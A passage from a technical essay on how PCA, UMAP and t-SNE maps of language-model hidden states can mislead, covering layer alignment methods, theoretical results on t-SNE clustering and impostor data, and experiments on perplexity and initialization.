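Both models showed a clear progression from layer to layer. All the points share the same axes, so a step on this map corresponds to a real difference between averages of the scaled vectors, which isn't true of steps between separate maps. Scaling keeps the longer vectors of the later layers from dominating the map, but it also removes the growth in length. Averaging makes the map readable, but each point then represents one position, such as position 500, across all 128 passages, and individual tokens may take quite different paths.

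The study also did not centre the data before PCA, so as to keep the origin in place. Without centring, PCA looks not for the direction of greatest variance but for the direction $v$ of unit length that maximises

$$(v\cdot\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v\cdot h) .$$

The first term can be large because all the vectors point roughly the same way. Suppose the mean has length 10, and the variance is 1 along the mean and 20 along a perpendicular direction. Uncentred PCA picks the direction of the mean, because the average squared projection is 10² + 1 = 101 there and only 20 in the other direction. The first axis then shows what the hidden states have in common instead of how they differ.

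Position in the text also accounts for much of the spread in the GPT-2 map. In the study's averages over passages, positions formed a wavy curve in every layer of GPT-2, but the pattern was less clear in Llama. Song and Zhong's measurements agree with this. Averaged over layers, the magnitude of the positional part relative to the mean-centered hidden states was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. So two GPT-2 tokens may be far apart on a pooled PCA map because one comes early in the text and the other late.

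The study also compared the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. In the middle layers of both models, the two kinds of output occupied clearly different regions under PCA and UMAP. But each model adds both to the same running sum, so separate regions on a pooled map do not prove that the vectors belong to different coordinate systems.

UMAP can also project all layers at once. Graphcore's *Example of using tensor_tracker to visualise the evolution of hidden state* (2023) does this in a few lines of code for a 92-token text in Pythia-410m, a language model with 24 layers. Including the input embeddings, each token has 25 vectors, for a total of 2,300 points. For ten of the tokens, the code then draws a line through the token's positions in layer order. Graphcore considers a joint fit reasonable because residual connections make the states of successive layers correlate.

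The line UMAP draws for a token across layers depends on which vectors are each point's nearest neighbours. The example uses 50 neighbours and cosine similarity. If a token's vectors from different layers resemble one another most, its 24 other vectors all fit among the 50 neighbours, and the line will tend to be short and continuous. If vectors from the same layer resemble one another more, the 91 other tokens in that layer can fill the neighbourhood, and the line will jump from one layer's cluster to the next. With 10 neighbours, the neighbourhood would hold only part of the token's path even in the first case.

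A later version of the study in ICLR Blogposts adds an appendix on the stability of its UMAP maps, which a reviewer had asked about. The maps were fitted on 100,000 component output vectors and show a different 500,000. Attention outputs separated from feed-forward outputs in every run. For Llama, however, a few remote outliers sometimes squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. This happened in three of the six printed runs, severely in one. Fitting on 500,000 vectors made the problem worse, and a day of adjusting the settings did not fix it.

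Some outliers were then traced back to the full space in the appendix. One came from a full stop in a recipe at block 20, and others from table lines in a different text at block 19. They almost overlapped on the map, but the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the table lines was only about 0.08. The main pattern held up in all these checks, but points from different layers can evidently coincide on a pooled UMAP map without being similar.

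Pooled t-SNE has drawbacks of its own. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016), in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, consider it for any data in which the same items recur at successive steps, as tokens do at successive layers. With 13 layers pooled, the basic algorithm has to compare 169 times as many pairs as with one. The map also becomes cluttered, and hiding all layers but one doesn't help much, because it leaves holes where the hidden points were, which a reader may mistake for gaps between groups.

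Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, expect a trade-off. One projection for all steps should make it easier to follow a point, but it probably represents each step less well because it has to place every point from every step at once. Separate projections should do the reverse. For hidden states, a pooled map is therefore the better choice for following "bank" from layer to layer, and a separate map for finding its neighbours after layer 6.

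### Rotating one map onto another

Procrustes alignment starts from finished separate maps. It shifts both maps so that their centres coincide, then rotates (and if necessary mirrors) the second so that its tokens lie as close as possible to their positions in the first. "As close as possible" means that the sum of the squared distances is smallest. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the centred positions of token $i$ in the first and second map, and no mirroring is needed, the best angle satisfies

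$$\tan\theta = \frac{\sum_i (b_{i,x}a_{i,y}-b_{i,y}a_{i,x})}{\sum_i (b_{i,x}a_{i,x}+b_{i,y}a_{i,y})} ,$$

with the signs of the two sums deciding the quadrant.

Take three tokens whose maps are already centred on the origin:

| Token | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 6 after rotation | Apparent movement before | Apparent movement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (3, 0) | (0, 5) | (4.7, −1.6) | 5.8 | 2.4 |
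| bank | (3, 3) | (−3, −1) | (0.0, 3.2) | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| loan | (−6, −3) | (3, −4) | (−4.7, −1.6) | 9.1 | 1.9 |

On the raw maps, "loan" appears to move the most. The two sums in the formula are −54 and −18, which gives a clockwise rotation of 108 degrees. After this rotation, "bank" has moved the most, and all three movements are much smaller.

The distances between the tokens suggest a simpler explanation, in which only "bank" moved. "River" and "loan" are 9.5 units apart in both maps, while "bank" goes from 3 units away from "river" to a point equally far from both. If "river" and "loan" stayed where they were, the correct rotation is 90 degrees and "bank" moved 6 units. Procrustes instead turns the map 18 degrees further and spreads the movement over all three tokens, because three moderate errors have a smaller sum of squares than one large error.

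With thousands of tokens, a single token that moves barely affects the rotation, but a whole cluster that moves affects it more. A researcher can fit the rotation using only tokens that should stay in place, but this requires knowing in advance which ones do. Rotation also can't align maps in which t-SNE has arranged the clusters differently, as Rauber and colleagues point out.

### Tying the maps together during the fit

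One can start t-SNE for layer 6 from the finished map of layer 5 instead of aligning the maps afterwards. Each token then starts at its layer 5 position and moves only if the optimisation moves it. Rauber and colleagues show how this can mislead, using 100 identical copies of a dataset, each with 2,000 points in 512 dimensions. All 100 maps should be the same, but they changed visibly between copies 1 and 50, and continued to change more slowly after that.

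This happened because t-SNE had not finished optimising. Each run continued the previous one, so the first map had received 1,000 steps of gradient descent and the fiftieth had received 50,000. In layer maps made this way, clusters may grow tighter with depth only because the later maps were optimised for longer. The opposite error is also possible, because points that are far apart on the map exert little force on each other. A new run may therefore fail to bring two points together even if they have become neighbours in the full space.

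Rauber and colleagues propose dynamic t-SNE, which fits all the maps at once and penalises movement between them. For $L$ layers and $N$ tokens, the loss becomes

$$C = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} C_\ell + \frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\lVert y_{i,\ell}-y_{i,\ell+1}\rVert^2 .$$

$C_\ell$ is the ordinary t-SNE loss for layer $\ell$, and $y_{i,\ell}$ is the position of token $i$ on that layer's map. The user sets $\lambda$, which controls how strongly the maps are aligned. At $\lambda=0$, the maps are independent. When $\lambda$ is positive, the penalty pulls each token towards the midpoint between its positions in the previous and next layers, while the t-SNE forces pull it towards its neighbours.

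They tested it on ten clusters of 200 points in 100 dimensions. At each of nine steps, every point moved 10% closer to the centre of its cluster, so the clusters shrank but stayed in place. The clusters still moved around between separate maps that began with identical starting positions. With $\lambda=0.1$, they stayed in similar relative positions and shrank in the later steps.

The penalty tends to make dynamic t-SNE show abrupt changes as gradual ones, which matters for claims about layer roles. Suppose a token's surroundings change abruptly between layers 6 and 7, and an accurate series of maps would move it 10 units. The squared distance is 100, but if the move is spread over five equal steps, the squared distances add up to only $5\times 2^2 = 20$. Rauber and colleagues also note that clear clusters in later maps can produce better separation in earlier ones. In a BERT series, a cluster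 that forms at layer 9 might start to appear at layer 7, which would blur the boundaries of phases like those van Aken and colleagues described.

Dynamic t-SNE also doesn't show how far a token moved in the full space. Rauber and colleagues considered scaling the penalty to that movement but decided against it, because t-SNE shows only relative positions. Aligned maps, like separate ones, therefore don't show a shift that all tokens share. A pooled PCA map can show it, so the two methods can give different results for the same layer and both be correct.

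Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Joint t-SNE for Comparable Projections of Multiple High-Dimensional Datasets*, tried to keep the maps comparable with less smoothing. Joint t-SNE adds a term that preserves the direction and distance between points from one map to the next where their surroundings in the data are similar. A token whose surroundings change is freer to move. Wang and colleagues tested the method on five clusters over four steps, where the true changes were known. Independent t-SNE runs produced misaligned maps. Identical starting positions helped, but clusters still moved needlessly. Dynamic t-SNE's smoothing distorted the second and third steps, while Joint t-SNE followed the true changes. The result is encouraging, but the method's inventors ran the comparison themselves, and the clusters are far simpler than the hidden states of a language model.

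UMAP also has an aligned version. *2-MAP* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds an alignment term to UMAP's loss to compare related datasets, such as the vectors that two networks compute for the same images.

Any of these ties can be too strong. Rauber and colleagues recommend first comparing the maps at $\lambda=0$ with those at some low value. If "bank" changes neighbours at layer 7 in both series, the change probably doesn't come from the penalty. If it changes them at layer 7 in one series and layer 5 in the other, the timing is in doubt.

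### Token trajectories in Semantic Pathway

*Semantic Pathway*, by Singh and Mueller, presents a 2025 tool that draws each token's path through GPT-2 as a line with one node per layer. They first tried PCA but chose t-SNE because it better preserved local structure. To avoid clutter, the display shows only the layers where the token changes most. Users can also see which vocabulary words have vectors most similar to a hidden state.

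Singh and Mueller describe a recurring pattern in which hidden states change gradually in the early layers, drift more in the middle and deeper ones, and follow paths that turn sharply or collapse inward at the last layer. They interpret this as a shift from gradual encoding to the final prediction.

How much of this reflects GPT-2 depends on how Singh and Mueller fitted t-SNE, and they do not specify in their description whether they used one fit for all the layers. If they fitted each layer separately, the turns have no meaning. If they pooled the layers, the sharp turn at the end is plausible, because the study in ICLR Blogposts found that vector length jumps in the last block and drops after the final normalisation. Even then, the turn might come partly from recording the last vector after that normalisation and the others before it. Singh and Mueller advise reading distances and trajectories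 only qualitatively.

The words nearest to the hidden states are relevant to the dispute about shared spaces. In the middle layers, they were often function words such as "of" and "in". At the last layer they were erratic and included "SPONSORED", so the tool turns this feature off there. Singh and Mueller explain that the last hidden state belongs to the output space, where closeness to the embeddings is no longer informative. But GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors for input and output, and it ranks words by comparing the last layer's hidden states with that table. GPT-2 compares them by inner product, which depends partly on the length of each word's vector. The tool uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. For example, GPT-2 ranks a word with length 5 and cosine 0.3 above a word with length 2 and cosine 0.5, while the tool ranks it below. The erratic words may therefore result from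 the tool's use of cosine similarity.

A more serious problem affects the tool's Compare Mode, which draws the path of one earlier token twice, once for each of two words that GPT-2 generates later. In the printed example, the two paths of "of" diverge. GPT-2 is a causal model, so as long as the text up to "of" stays the same, the token's hidden states do too, apart from tiny rounding errors. Singh and Mueller are therefore wrong to attribute the divergence to GPT-2 recomputing its hidden states at each step, and to say that earlier tokens shift as the text grows.

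The most likely cause is the projection, since t-SNE is refitted after each added word and each new fit can move all the old points. Singh and Mueller note that the paths sometimes diverge even when the attention patterns are nearly identical, as one would expect if only the map had changed. Subtracting the two 768-number vectors for "of" at each layer would confirm this, since the result should be almost exactly zero.

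## What mathematical results say about reading a t-SNE map

Refitting t-SNE can make a token's path diverge even when its hidden states have not changed. Since 2017, several teams have proved results about how tightly the data determine the map. Some show that well-separated clusters in the data appear as clusters on the map, while others show that a clearly clustered map can come from data with hardly any separation.

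### When clusters in the data appear on the map

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies all affinities by a factor $\alpha$. They make three assumptions. Two points of the same cluster have an affinity of at least $1/(10nm)$, where $n$ is the number of points and $m$ the size of the cluster. All map points start within a tiny square around the origin. And $\alpha$ and the step size $h$ satisfy, for each point $i$ of the cluster,

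$$\frac{1}{100}\;\le\;\alpha h\sum_{j\text{ in same cluster}} p_{ij}\;\le\;\frac{9}{10}.$$

The cluster then shrinks exponentially fast on the map until its diameter is at most

$$c\,h\Big(\alpha\sum_{j\text{ in other clusters}}p_{ij}+\frac1n\Big),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The less affinity the cluster's points have to other clusters, the tighter the final clump.

Tight clumps don't guarantee a readable map, because two of them could end up in the same place. Linderman and Steinerberger call this extremely unlikely after a random start, but they do not exclude it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, do exclude it under stricter conditions. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart on the map as either is from any point outside the cluster. With probability at least 0.99 over the random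 starting positions, every cluster is visible in this sense if:

- squared distances within a cluster are nearly equal: for some number $b$, none is below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$;
- squared distances between two clusters are at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger of their two values of $b$;
- no cluster is smaller than a tenth of the average size, and the number of clusters $k$ is far below $n^{1/5}$;
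- the squared width of each point's Gaussian is $\gamma/4$ times the squared distance to its nearest neighbour;
- $\alpha$ lies well above $k^2\sqrt n\log n$ and well below $n$, with a step size of 1.

Few layer maps will meet all of these conditions. For 20,000 tokens, $n^{1/5}$ is about 7, so the theorem covers only a handful of clusters. Even with two clusters, $\alpha$ would need to be well above 5,600, whereas common software uses 12 with a step size of 200. The theorem also covers only the early exaggeration phase, not the later steps that produce the finished map.

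The proof also helps explain how the clusters are arranged. The points start at random positions, so their average position, the cluster centre, differs slightly from cluster to cluster. The centres barely move while the clusters shrink, so chance determines which clusters are next to each other at the end of this phase.

The theorem requires only a small separation between clusters. For round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ directions, it is enough for the means to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the 768 dimensions of BERT-base, this is about 5.3, while two points from the same cloud are typically about 39 apart. Arora and colleagues also prove a partial result for two clouds with the same mean, where one is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. Nearly all of the narrower cloud still shows up as a cluster. A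 group can therefore stand out on a map even if it has the same average as the points around it.

t-SNE may fail to show clusters when the data don't meet Arora and colleagues' conditions. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) describes 2021 experiments by Yang and colleagues on real data sets that had clear clusters but violated these conditions. t-SNE did not reveal the clusters at any perplexity the researchers tried, and a layout with a lower loss sometimes showed them less well. So if a layer's map shows no clusters, that is weak evidence that the layer has none.

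According to Linderman and Steinerberger, if the data are clustered, $\alpha$ is large and the map shows $k$ clusters, then the data have exactly $k$ clusters. But this assumes that the data are clustered, which is usually what someone looking at a layer map wants to find out.

### A constant that cancels

Bergam and colleagues took up the converse and found that the map does not determine how strongly the data are clustered. Their argument rests on a short calculation. Add the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between different points. In the formula for the affinities, each exponential then gains the same factor:

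$$\frac{e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-(\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\ne i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}
=p_{j|i}.$$

The factor cancels at every width $\sigma_i$, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity finds the same width as before, and all the affinities stay the same. Since t-SNE's loss depends on the data only through the affinities, the loss of every possible map is also unchanged.

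Points with the new distances always exist. One way to build them is to give each point its own extra axis and place it at $\sqrt{C/2}$ on that axis. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{C/2}$ on each of two extra axes, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance. This uses $n$ extra dimensions, but Bergam and colleagues show that $n-1$ dimensions in total are enough.

Suppose two groups of equal size have squared distances of 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups, and we add 100 to every squared distance. The silhouette score of a point is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group.

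| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a group | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between groups | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Affinity within a group relative to between groups, at width 1 | 55 to 1 | 55 to 1 |

In the original data, each point is three times as far from points in the other group as from points in its own. After the change, points in the other group are only 4% farther away. The two data sets nevertheless have the same optimal maps at every perplexity.

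### Impostor data sets

Bergam and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any data set divided into clusters of at least two points each, and any number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose average silhouette score is $\epsilon$ times the original one and whose stationary layouts (those with zero gradient) are the same at every perplexity. They also construct a single map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 that is optimal for a series of data sets whose own scores range from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

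An impostor dataset constructed from measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers, was much less separated than the real data, yet the two produced practically indistinguishable t-SNE maps.

The impostor preserves the order of the distances. If "river" is closer to "bank" than "loan" is, it remains closer after any constant is added. So the theorem gives no reason to doubt that a token's neighbours on the map are nearer to it in the original space than other tokens are, but a reader cannot tell from the map whether they are nearer by a factor of three or by 4%.

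Running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact invariance, because PCA can discard some of the directions that hold the added distance. But in tests with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from data sets with very different silhouette scores. UMAP is not exactly invariant either, but its map of the impostor cells looked much like its map of the real ones, apart from the positions of the clusters.

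### Nearly equal distances can produce any map

Shrinking all distances before adding the constant can make an impostor extreme. In the example above, dividing the squared distances by 900 and adding 1 makes them about 1.001 within groups and 1.010 between groups. The distances themselves then agree to within half a percent, but the map still shows two groups.

The same recipe works for any starting data. Bergam and colleagues prove that if two layouts are each stationary for some data set of $n$ points, then however different the layouts are, they are also stationary for two data sets that are nearly the same. Each layout is stationary for one of the two, and the corresponding squared distances in these data sets differ by as small a percentage as one likes. Every layout that is stationary for some data set is also stationary for one whose points are all almost equally far apart. To demonstrate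 this, they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most 1% and obtained very different maps.

They chose those small changes deliberately, and random changes may not have the same effect. Haridas and Murray summarise a 2026 result by Li and Mossel on large numbers of points drawn from a high-dimensional sphere. Such points are nearly equidistant, and the best possible map puts most of them in one small ball rather than in false clusters.

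Gradient descent doesn't always reach the optimum, though. Haridas and Murray study data spread evenly in all directions around a centre, with no clusters. They argue that the t-SNE loss then has infinitely many stationary layouts, even if rotated and mirrored copies count as one, and that some of these layouts show separate clusters. Their argument pairs a symmetry of the data, such as rotation by a third of a turn, with the same symmetry of the map. If the starting layout has this symmetry, gradient descent preserves it at every step, so the final layout has it too. The final theorem depends on two unproved conjectures. A stationary layout may also be a saddle, which gradient descent can leave after a small disturbance, so the result does not show how often an ordinary run ends in false clusters.

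### One point among 400

The theorems on impostors concern changes to all the distances at once, but Bergam and colleagues also found that a single extra point can ruin a map. They drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all the data, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but remained visible in the PCA map. The effect persisted with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

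Adding a point at the centre weakens the clusters because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. If the clouds have 2,000 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and their means are not too far apart, a point is about $\sqrt{2000}$, or 45, units from the centre but about $\sqrt{4000}$, or 63, units from any other point. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. If a point's 399 original neighbours are all equally far away and the perplexity is 30, t-SNE must assign about 55% of the point's affinity to the added point and only about 0.1% to each of the others. The slight preference for points of the same cloud, which produced the clusters before, then has much less effect.

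At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding one point can make the t-SNE maps of two data sets indistinguishable, even though one data set has a silhouette score of 0.42 and the other has no clusters.

They ran a larger test on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each of which the Transformer RoBERTa had turned into a vector of 1,024 numbers. To make the harmful "poison points", they found two cluster centres with k-means and averaged one of them with ten random articles. Adding 220 poison points, about a tenth of the data, could halve the silhouette score of the original articles on the map. Adding about 1,100 distant outliers did not degrade the clusters.

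Poison points can probably arise by accident in token maps, because an average lies closer to the centre than the vectors it combines. If the tokens in a pool vary independently in $d$ directions with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two single tokens is about $2d$. The squared distance from any other token is only about $1.5d$ for the average of the two tokens in "chocolate cake", and about $1.1d$ for the average of a ten-token phrase. Real hidden states are not independent, so the effect may be smaller. But an analyst who mixes averaged phrases with single tokens, or adds each class's average vector as a landmark, should check that the clusters look the same without the averages.

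### Outliers that look ordinary

Bergam and colleagues prove that no stationary t-SNE layout can show a point as extremely far from the rest, which explains why the distant points did so little damage. They measure how extreme a point is by the width of the empty strip that separates it from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). For a large data set, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 on the map, however large it is in the data.

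The reason is that a point's affinities in the data add up to at least $1/(2n)$, no matter how isolated it is, while a remote point's affinities on the map can be almost zero. If a map of 1,000 points has 999 within a region 10 units across and the last one 100 units away, the last point's affinities add up to at most 0.00001 on the map but at least 0.0005 in the data, about 50 times as much. The springs between this point and the rest therefore pull it inwards, so the layout cannot be stationary.

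In practice, t-SNE suppresses outliers far more than the theorem requires. Bergam and colleagues rarely saw a ratio above 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate.

Van Aken and colleagues saw the answer "detention" stand apart on a PCA map of BERT's last layer. PCA can show such a separation at its full size, but t-SNE might place the same token at the edge of a cluster. GPT-2's first token, which dominated its PCA map, is an even clearer example, because t-SNE would have to draw it fairly close to the other tokens.

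### Exaggerated clusters or filtered noise

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance behind the exaggerated clusters may also be useful. John Lee and Michel Verleysen argued in 2011 that it helps t-SNE cope with high-dimensional data, where distances tend to become nearly equal. Independent noise in many coordinates adds almost the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores any constant added to all of them. Bergam and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the maps hardly changed.

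Noise of this kind also shows how the theorem applies to hidden states. An exact impostor may need nearly as many dimensions as there are points, and the hidden states of 20,000 tokens in BERT-base have only 768 dimensions. But suppose tokens have squared distances of 1 within groups and 9 between them, and independent noise in the 768 coordinates adds an average of 20 to each squared distance. The amount added varies between pairs with a standard deviation of only 1 to 1.4, well below the difference of 8 between the within-group and between-group squared distances. The silhouette score falls from 0.67 to about 0.15, but t-SNE would still separate the groups.

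Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. The two Gaussian clouds in 768 dimensions with means 5.3 apart have a silhouette score of about 0.01, which suggests no clusters. Yet a flat boundary halfway between the means puts 99.6% of the points on the correct side, so the two groups are real, even though their difference accounts for very little of the distance between points. The impostor with squared distances of 101 and 109 also satisfies Arora and colleagues' definition of well-separated clusters if $\gamma$ is small enough (just under 0.008 for 20,000 points). The guarantees and the impostor theorems therefore don't contradict each other. t-SNE can reveal a small systematic difference that the silhouette score nearly misses, but the map does not show that the difference is small.

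### Limits for any flat map

Some errors would remain even with a better algorithm. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, consider every method of drawing points in few dimensions. Given a list of which points are neighbours, they ask for a map in which neighbours are closer than some distance $r$ and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to early exaggeration.) With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover the whole list by connecting every pair of points closer than $r$.

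For example, suppose a comma is a neighbour of six words, none of which are neighbours of one another. On a flat map with $\alpha = 1$, all six must lie within $r$ of the comma but at least $r$ apart. Seen from the comma, any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart. Only five words can fit around the comma this way, so at least one relation on the map will be wrong. A poison point is the same problem on a larger scale, with hundreds of points that are close to the centre but not to each other.

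Snoeck and colleagues prove that, for most possible neighbour lists on $n$ points, a map with $\alpha=1$ in ordinary Euclidean space needs a number of dimensions proportional to $n$. Their bound already rules out a flat map for most lists on 100 points. But in these lists a typical point is a neighbour of half the others, unlike in the neighbourhoods t-SNE uses. If every point has the same small number $k$ of neighbours, on the order of $k^2\log n$ dimensions are enough. Their general lower bound for such lists also grows with $n$, but slowly. For 20,000 points with 30 neighbours each, it is below 2, so it does not by itself exclude a flat map.

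A map with $\alpha$ above 1 typically needs a number of dimensions that grows with $\log n$, even when the data has clear clusters, with all the points of a cluster being neighbours of one another and only some pairs from different clusters being neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues point out that this is compatible with Arora and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns whole clusters and not individual neighbours. A map can put "bank" in the right cluster and still give it some wrong neighbours within that cluster. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how large a share of the neighbour relations a flat map can preserve.

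### When a token joins or leaves a cluster

None of these theorems is about Transformers or series of maps, so their consequences for tracking tokens have to be inferred. Suppose "bank" lies among river words on the map for layer 5 and among money words on the map for layer 6. If both maps are accurate about neighbours, the order of its distances to other words has changed, so layer 6 has changed the vector for "bank" or the vectors for the words around it, though the change could be almost any size.

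In both data sets in the table, the centres of the two groups are $\sqrt 8$, or 2.8, units apart, so a token that moves from its place in one group to the corresponding place in the other travels 2.8 units. This is nearly three times the token's distance from its closest neighbours in the original data, but little more than a quarter of the corresponding distance in the shifted data. The t-SNE maps show the same leap in both cases. A reader therefore cannot tell from a wide white gap between two layers whether a token that crosses it has changed completely or only slightly.

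A token outside a cluster can also cause the cluster to break up on the map. If a comma moves to the centre of the pool at layer 8 and becomes the nearest neighbour of most other tokens, it can draw affinity away from every cluster, even if the distances within the clusters stay the same. An analyst can look for such a token by counting how often each token appears in the others' neighbour lists in the full space, and then refit the map without it.

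On a t-SNE map, it is harder to see a token leave a cluster than join one. If a token moves far away from all the others, t-SNE will still draw it near some of them, perhaps at the edge of its old cluster. So if "detention" seems to stay in its cluster from layer 10 to layer 12, this is poor evidence that its hidden state stayed close to those of the other tokens in the cluster.

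## Experiments on t-SNE settings and on unusual features of hidden states

Changing only the perplexity or the random seed between two maps can make a token seem to leave its cluster. Several researchers have tested how much such settings matter by running t-SNE on data with a known structure.

### Perplexity, cluster size and gaps

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) made up small data sets and ran t-SNE on each at several perplexities between 2 and 100, usually for 5,000 steps, to plot the results.

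| Data | What the maps showed |
|---|---|
| Two well-separated clusters | two clusters at perplexities 5 to 50; merged at 100, too high for so few points |
| Two clusters, one 10 times as spread out | two clusters of about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, one gap 5 times as wide as another | correct gaps at perplexity 50, equal gaps at lower values |
| The same with 200 points per cluster | wrong gaps at every perplexity they tried |
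| 500 points of pure noise in 100 dimensions | dramatic clumps at perplexity 2, an even spread at 30 |
| A tight group inside one 50 times as wide | tight group far too large at 30; outer group bent into a ring at 50 |

The gaps between clusters were accurate at a perplexity of 50 with 150 points, but not with 600. A setting that works on a small sample of tokens may therefore fail on the full pool. Cluster size is also unreliable evidence, because t-SNE evens out density. If the occurrences of "bank" form a smaller cluster after layer 9 than after layer 3, BERT has not necessarily moved them closer together.

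The random seed affects a t-SNE map more at some perplexities than at others. For points along a knotted loop, five runs at perplexity 2 gave two circles and three differently broken curves. At perplexity 50, all five runs gave the same map apart from rotation and mirroring. Stopping too early also distorts a map, and Wattenberg and colleagues found no fixed number of steps that is always enough.

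In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) found that a perplexity of about 1% of the number of points can help preserve medium-scale structure. For Wilie and colleagues' 30,907 samples, that would be about 309, six times their highest setting. The rule may not transfer exactly from single-cell data to hidden states, but it suggests that 5 to 50 is a narrow range to test for so many samples.

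t-SNE can also break up continuous shapes. In *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) projected a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, and both t-SNE and UMAP split connected parts of the animal into false clusters. A gradual range of word meanings might split in the same way.

### Where the points start

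Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, tested how much the starting positions matter, using 7,000 points from a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP drew a torn tangle. Both drew a circle when they started from a rough layout, computed with PCA for t-SNE and, for UMAP, with Laplacian eigenmaps, which derives positions from a graph of neighbours.

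They then reran an earlier comparison of UMAP and t-SNE on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. In the earlier comparison, UMAP's maps were more consistent than t-SNE's, but t-SNE had started from random positions and UMAP from eigenmaps. The table gives the correlation between cells' coordinates on a map of 200,000 sampled cells and their coordinates on a map of the full data, ignoring whether one map is a mirror image of the other.

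| Method and start | First data set | Second data set | Third data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| UMAP, eigenmaps | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The PCA start also helped t-SNE preserve distances between cells, with correlations rising from 0.32, 0.36 and 0.18 to 0.59, 0.66 and 0.28. UMAP's supposed advantage came from its starting positions. The study in ICLR Blogposts preferred UMAP on the grounds that it better maintains the relations between distant groups. These results weaken that argument, except when the alternative is t-SNE with a random start.

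A poor initialization can also affect a token's neighbours in the map. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* shows a randomly initialized UMAP map of blood cells in which one cell type splits into two groups on opposite sides of a larger cluster. The two groups share many neighbours in the data, so the gap between them is artificial. A tracked token in such a group could land on either side, depending on the seed.

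### The dispute over cell maps

The best-known criticism of t-SNE and UMAP maps comes from biology. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest on the map. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. Two lists of 30 at a distance of 0.7 share about 14 neighbours, so a typical cell kept fewer than half of its neighbours on the map.

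They also examined whether cells from different sources mix. Two methods of merging a pair of data sets mixed the cells about equally well in the full space, but only one result looked well mixed on the UMAP maps. They found similar distortions with t-SNE. The maps on which languages or review domains seem to overlap could be distorted in the same way.

Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in any shape they chose while preserving the distances between cells as far as possible. In their most famous example, the shape is an elephant. They scored it on two correlations with the full space, one for distances between cell types and one for the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and they concluded that such maps are arbitrary and counterproductive even for exploring data.

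Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measure only distances, which t-SNE does not try to preserve. They added tests of neighbourhoods, using ten neighbours per cell:

| Test | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Map neighbours predict the cell's type | over 90% correct | under 62% correct |
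| Map neighbours are also neighbours in the full space | 15% to 40% | under 5% |

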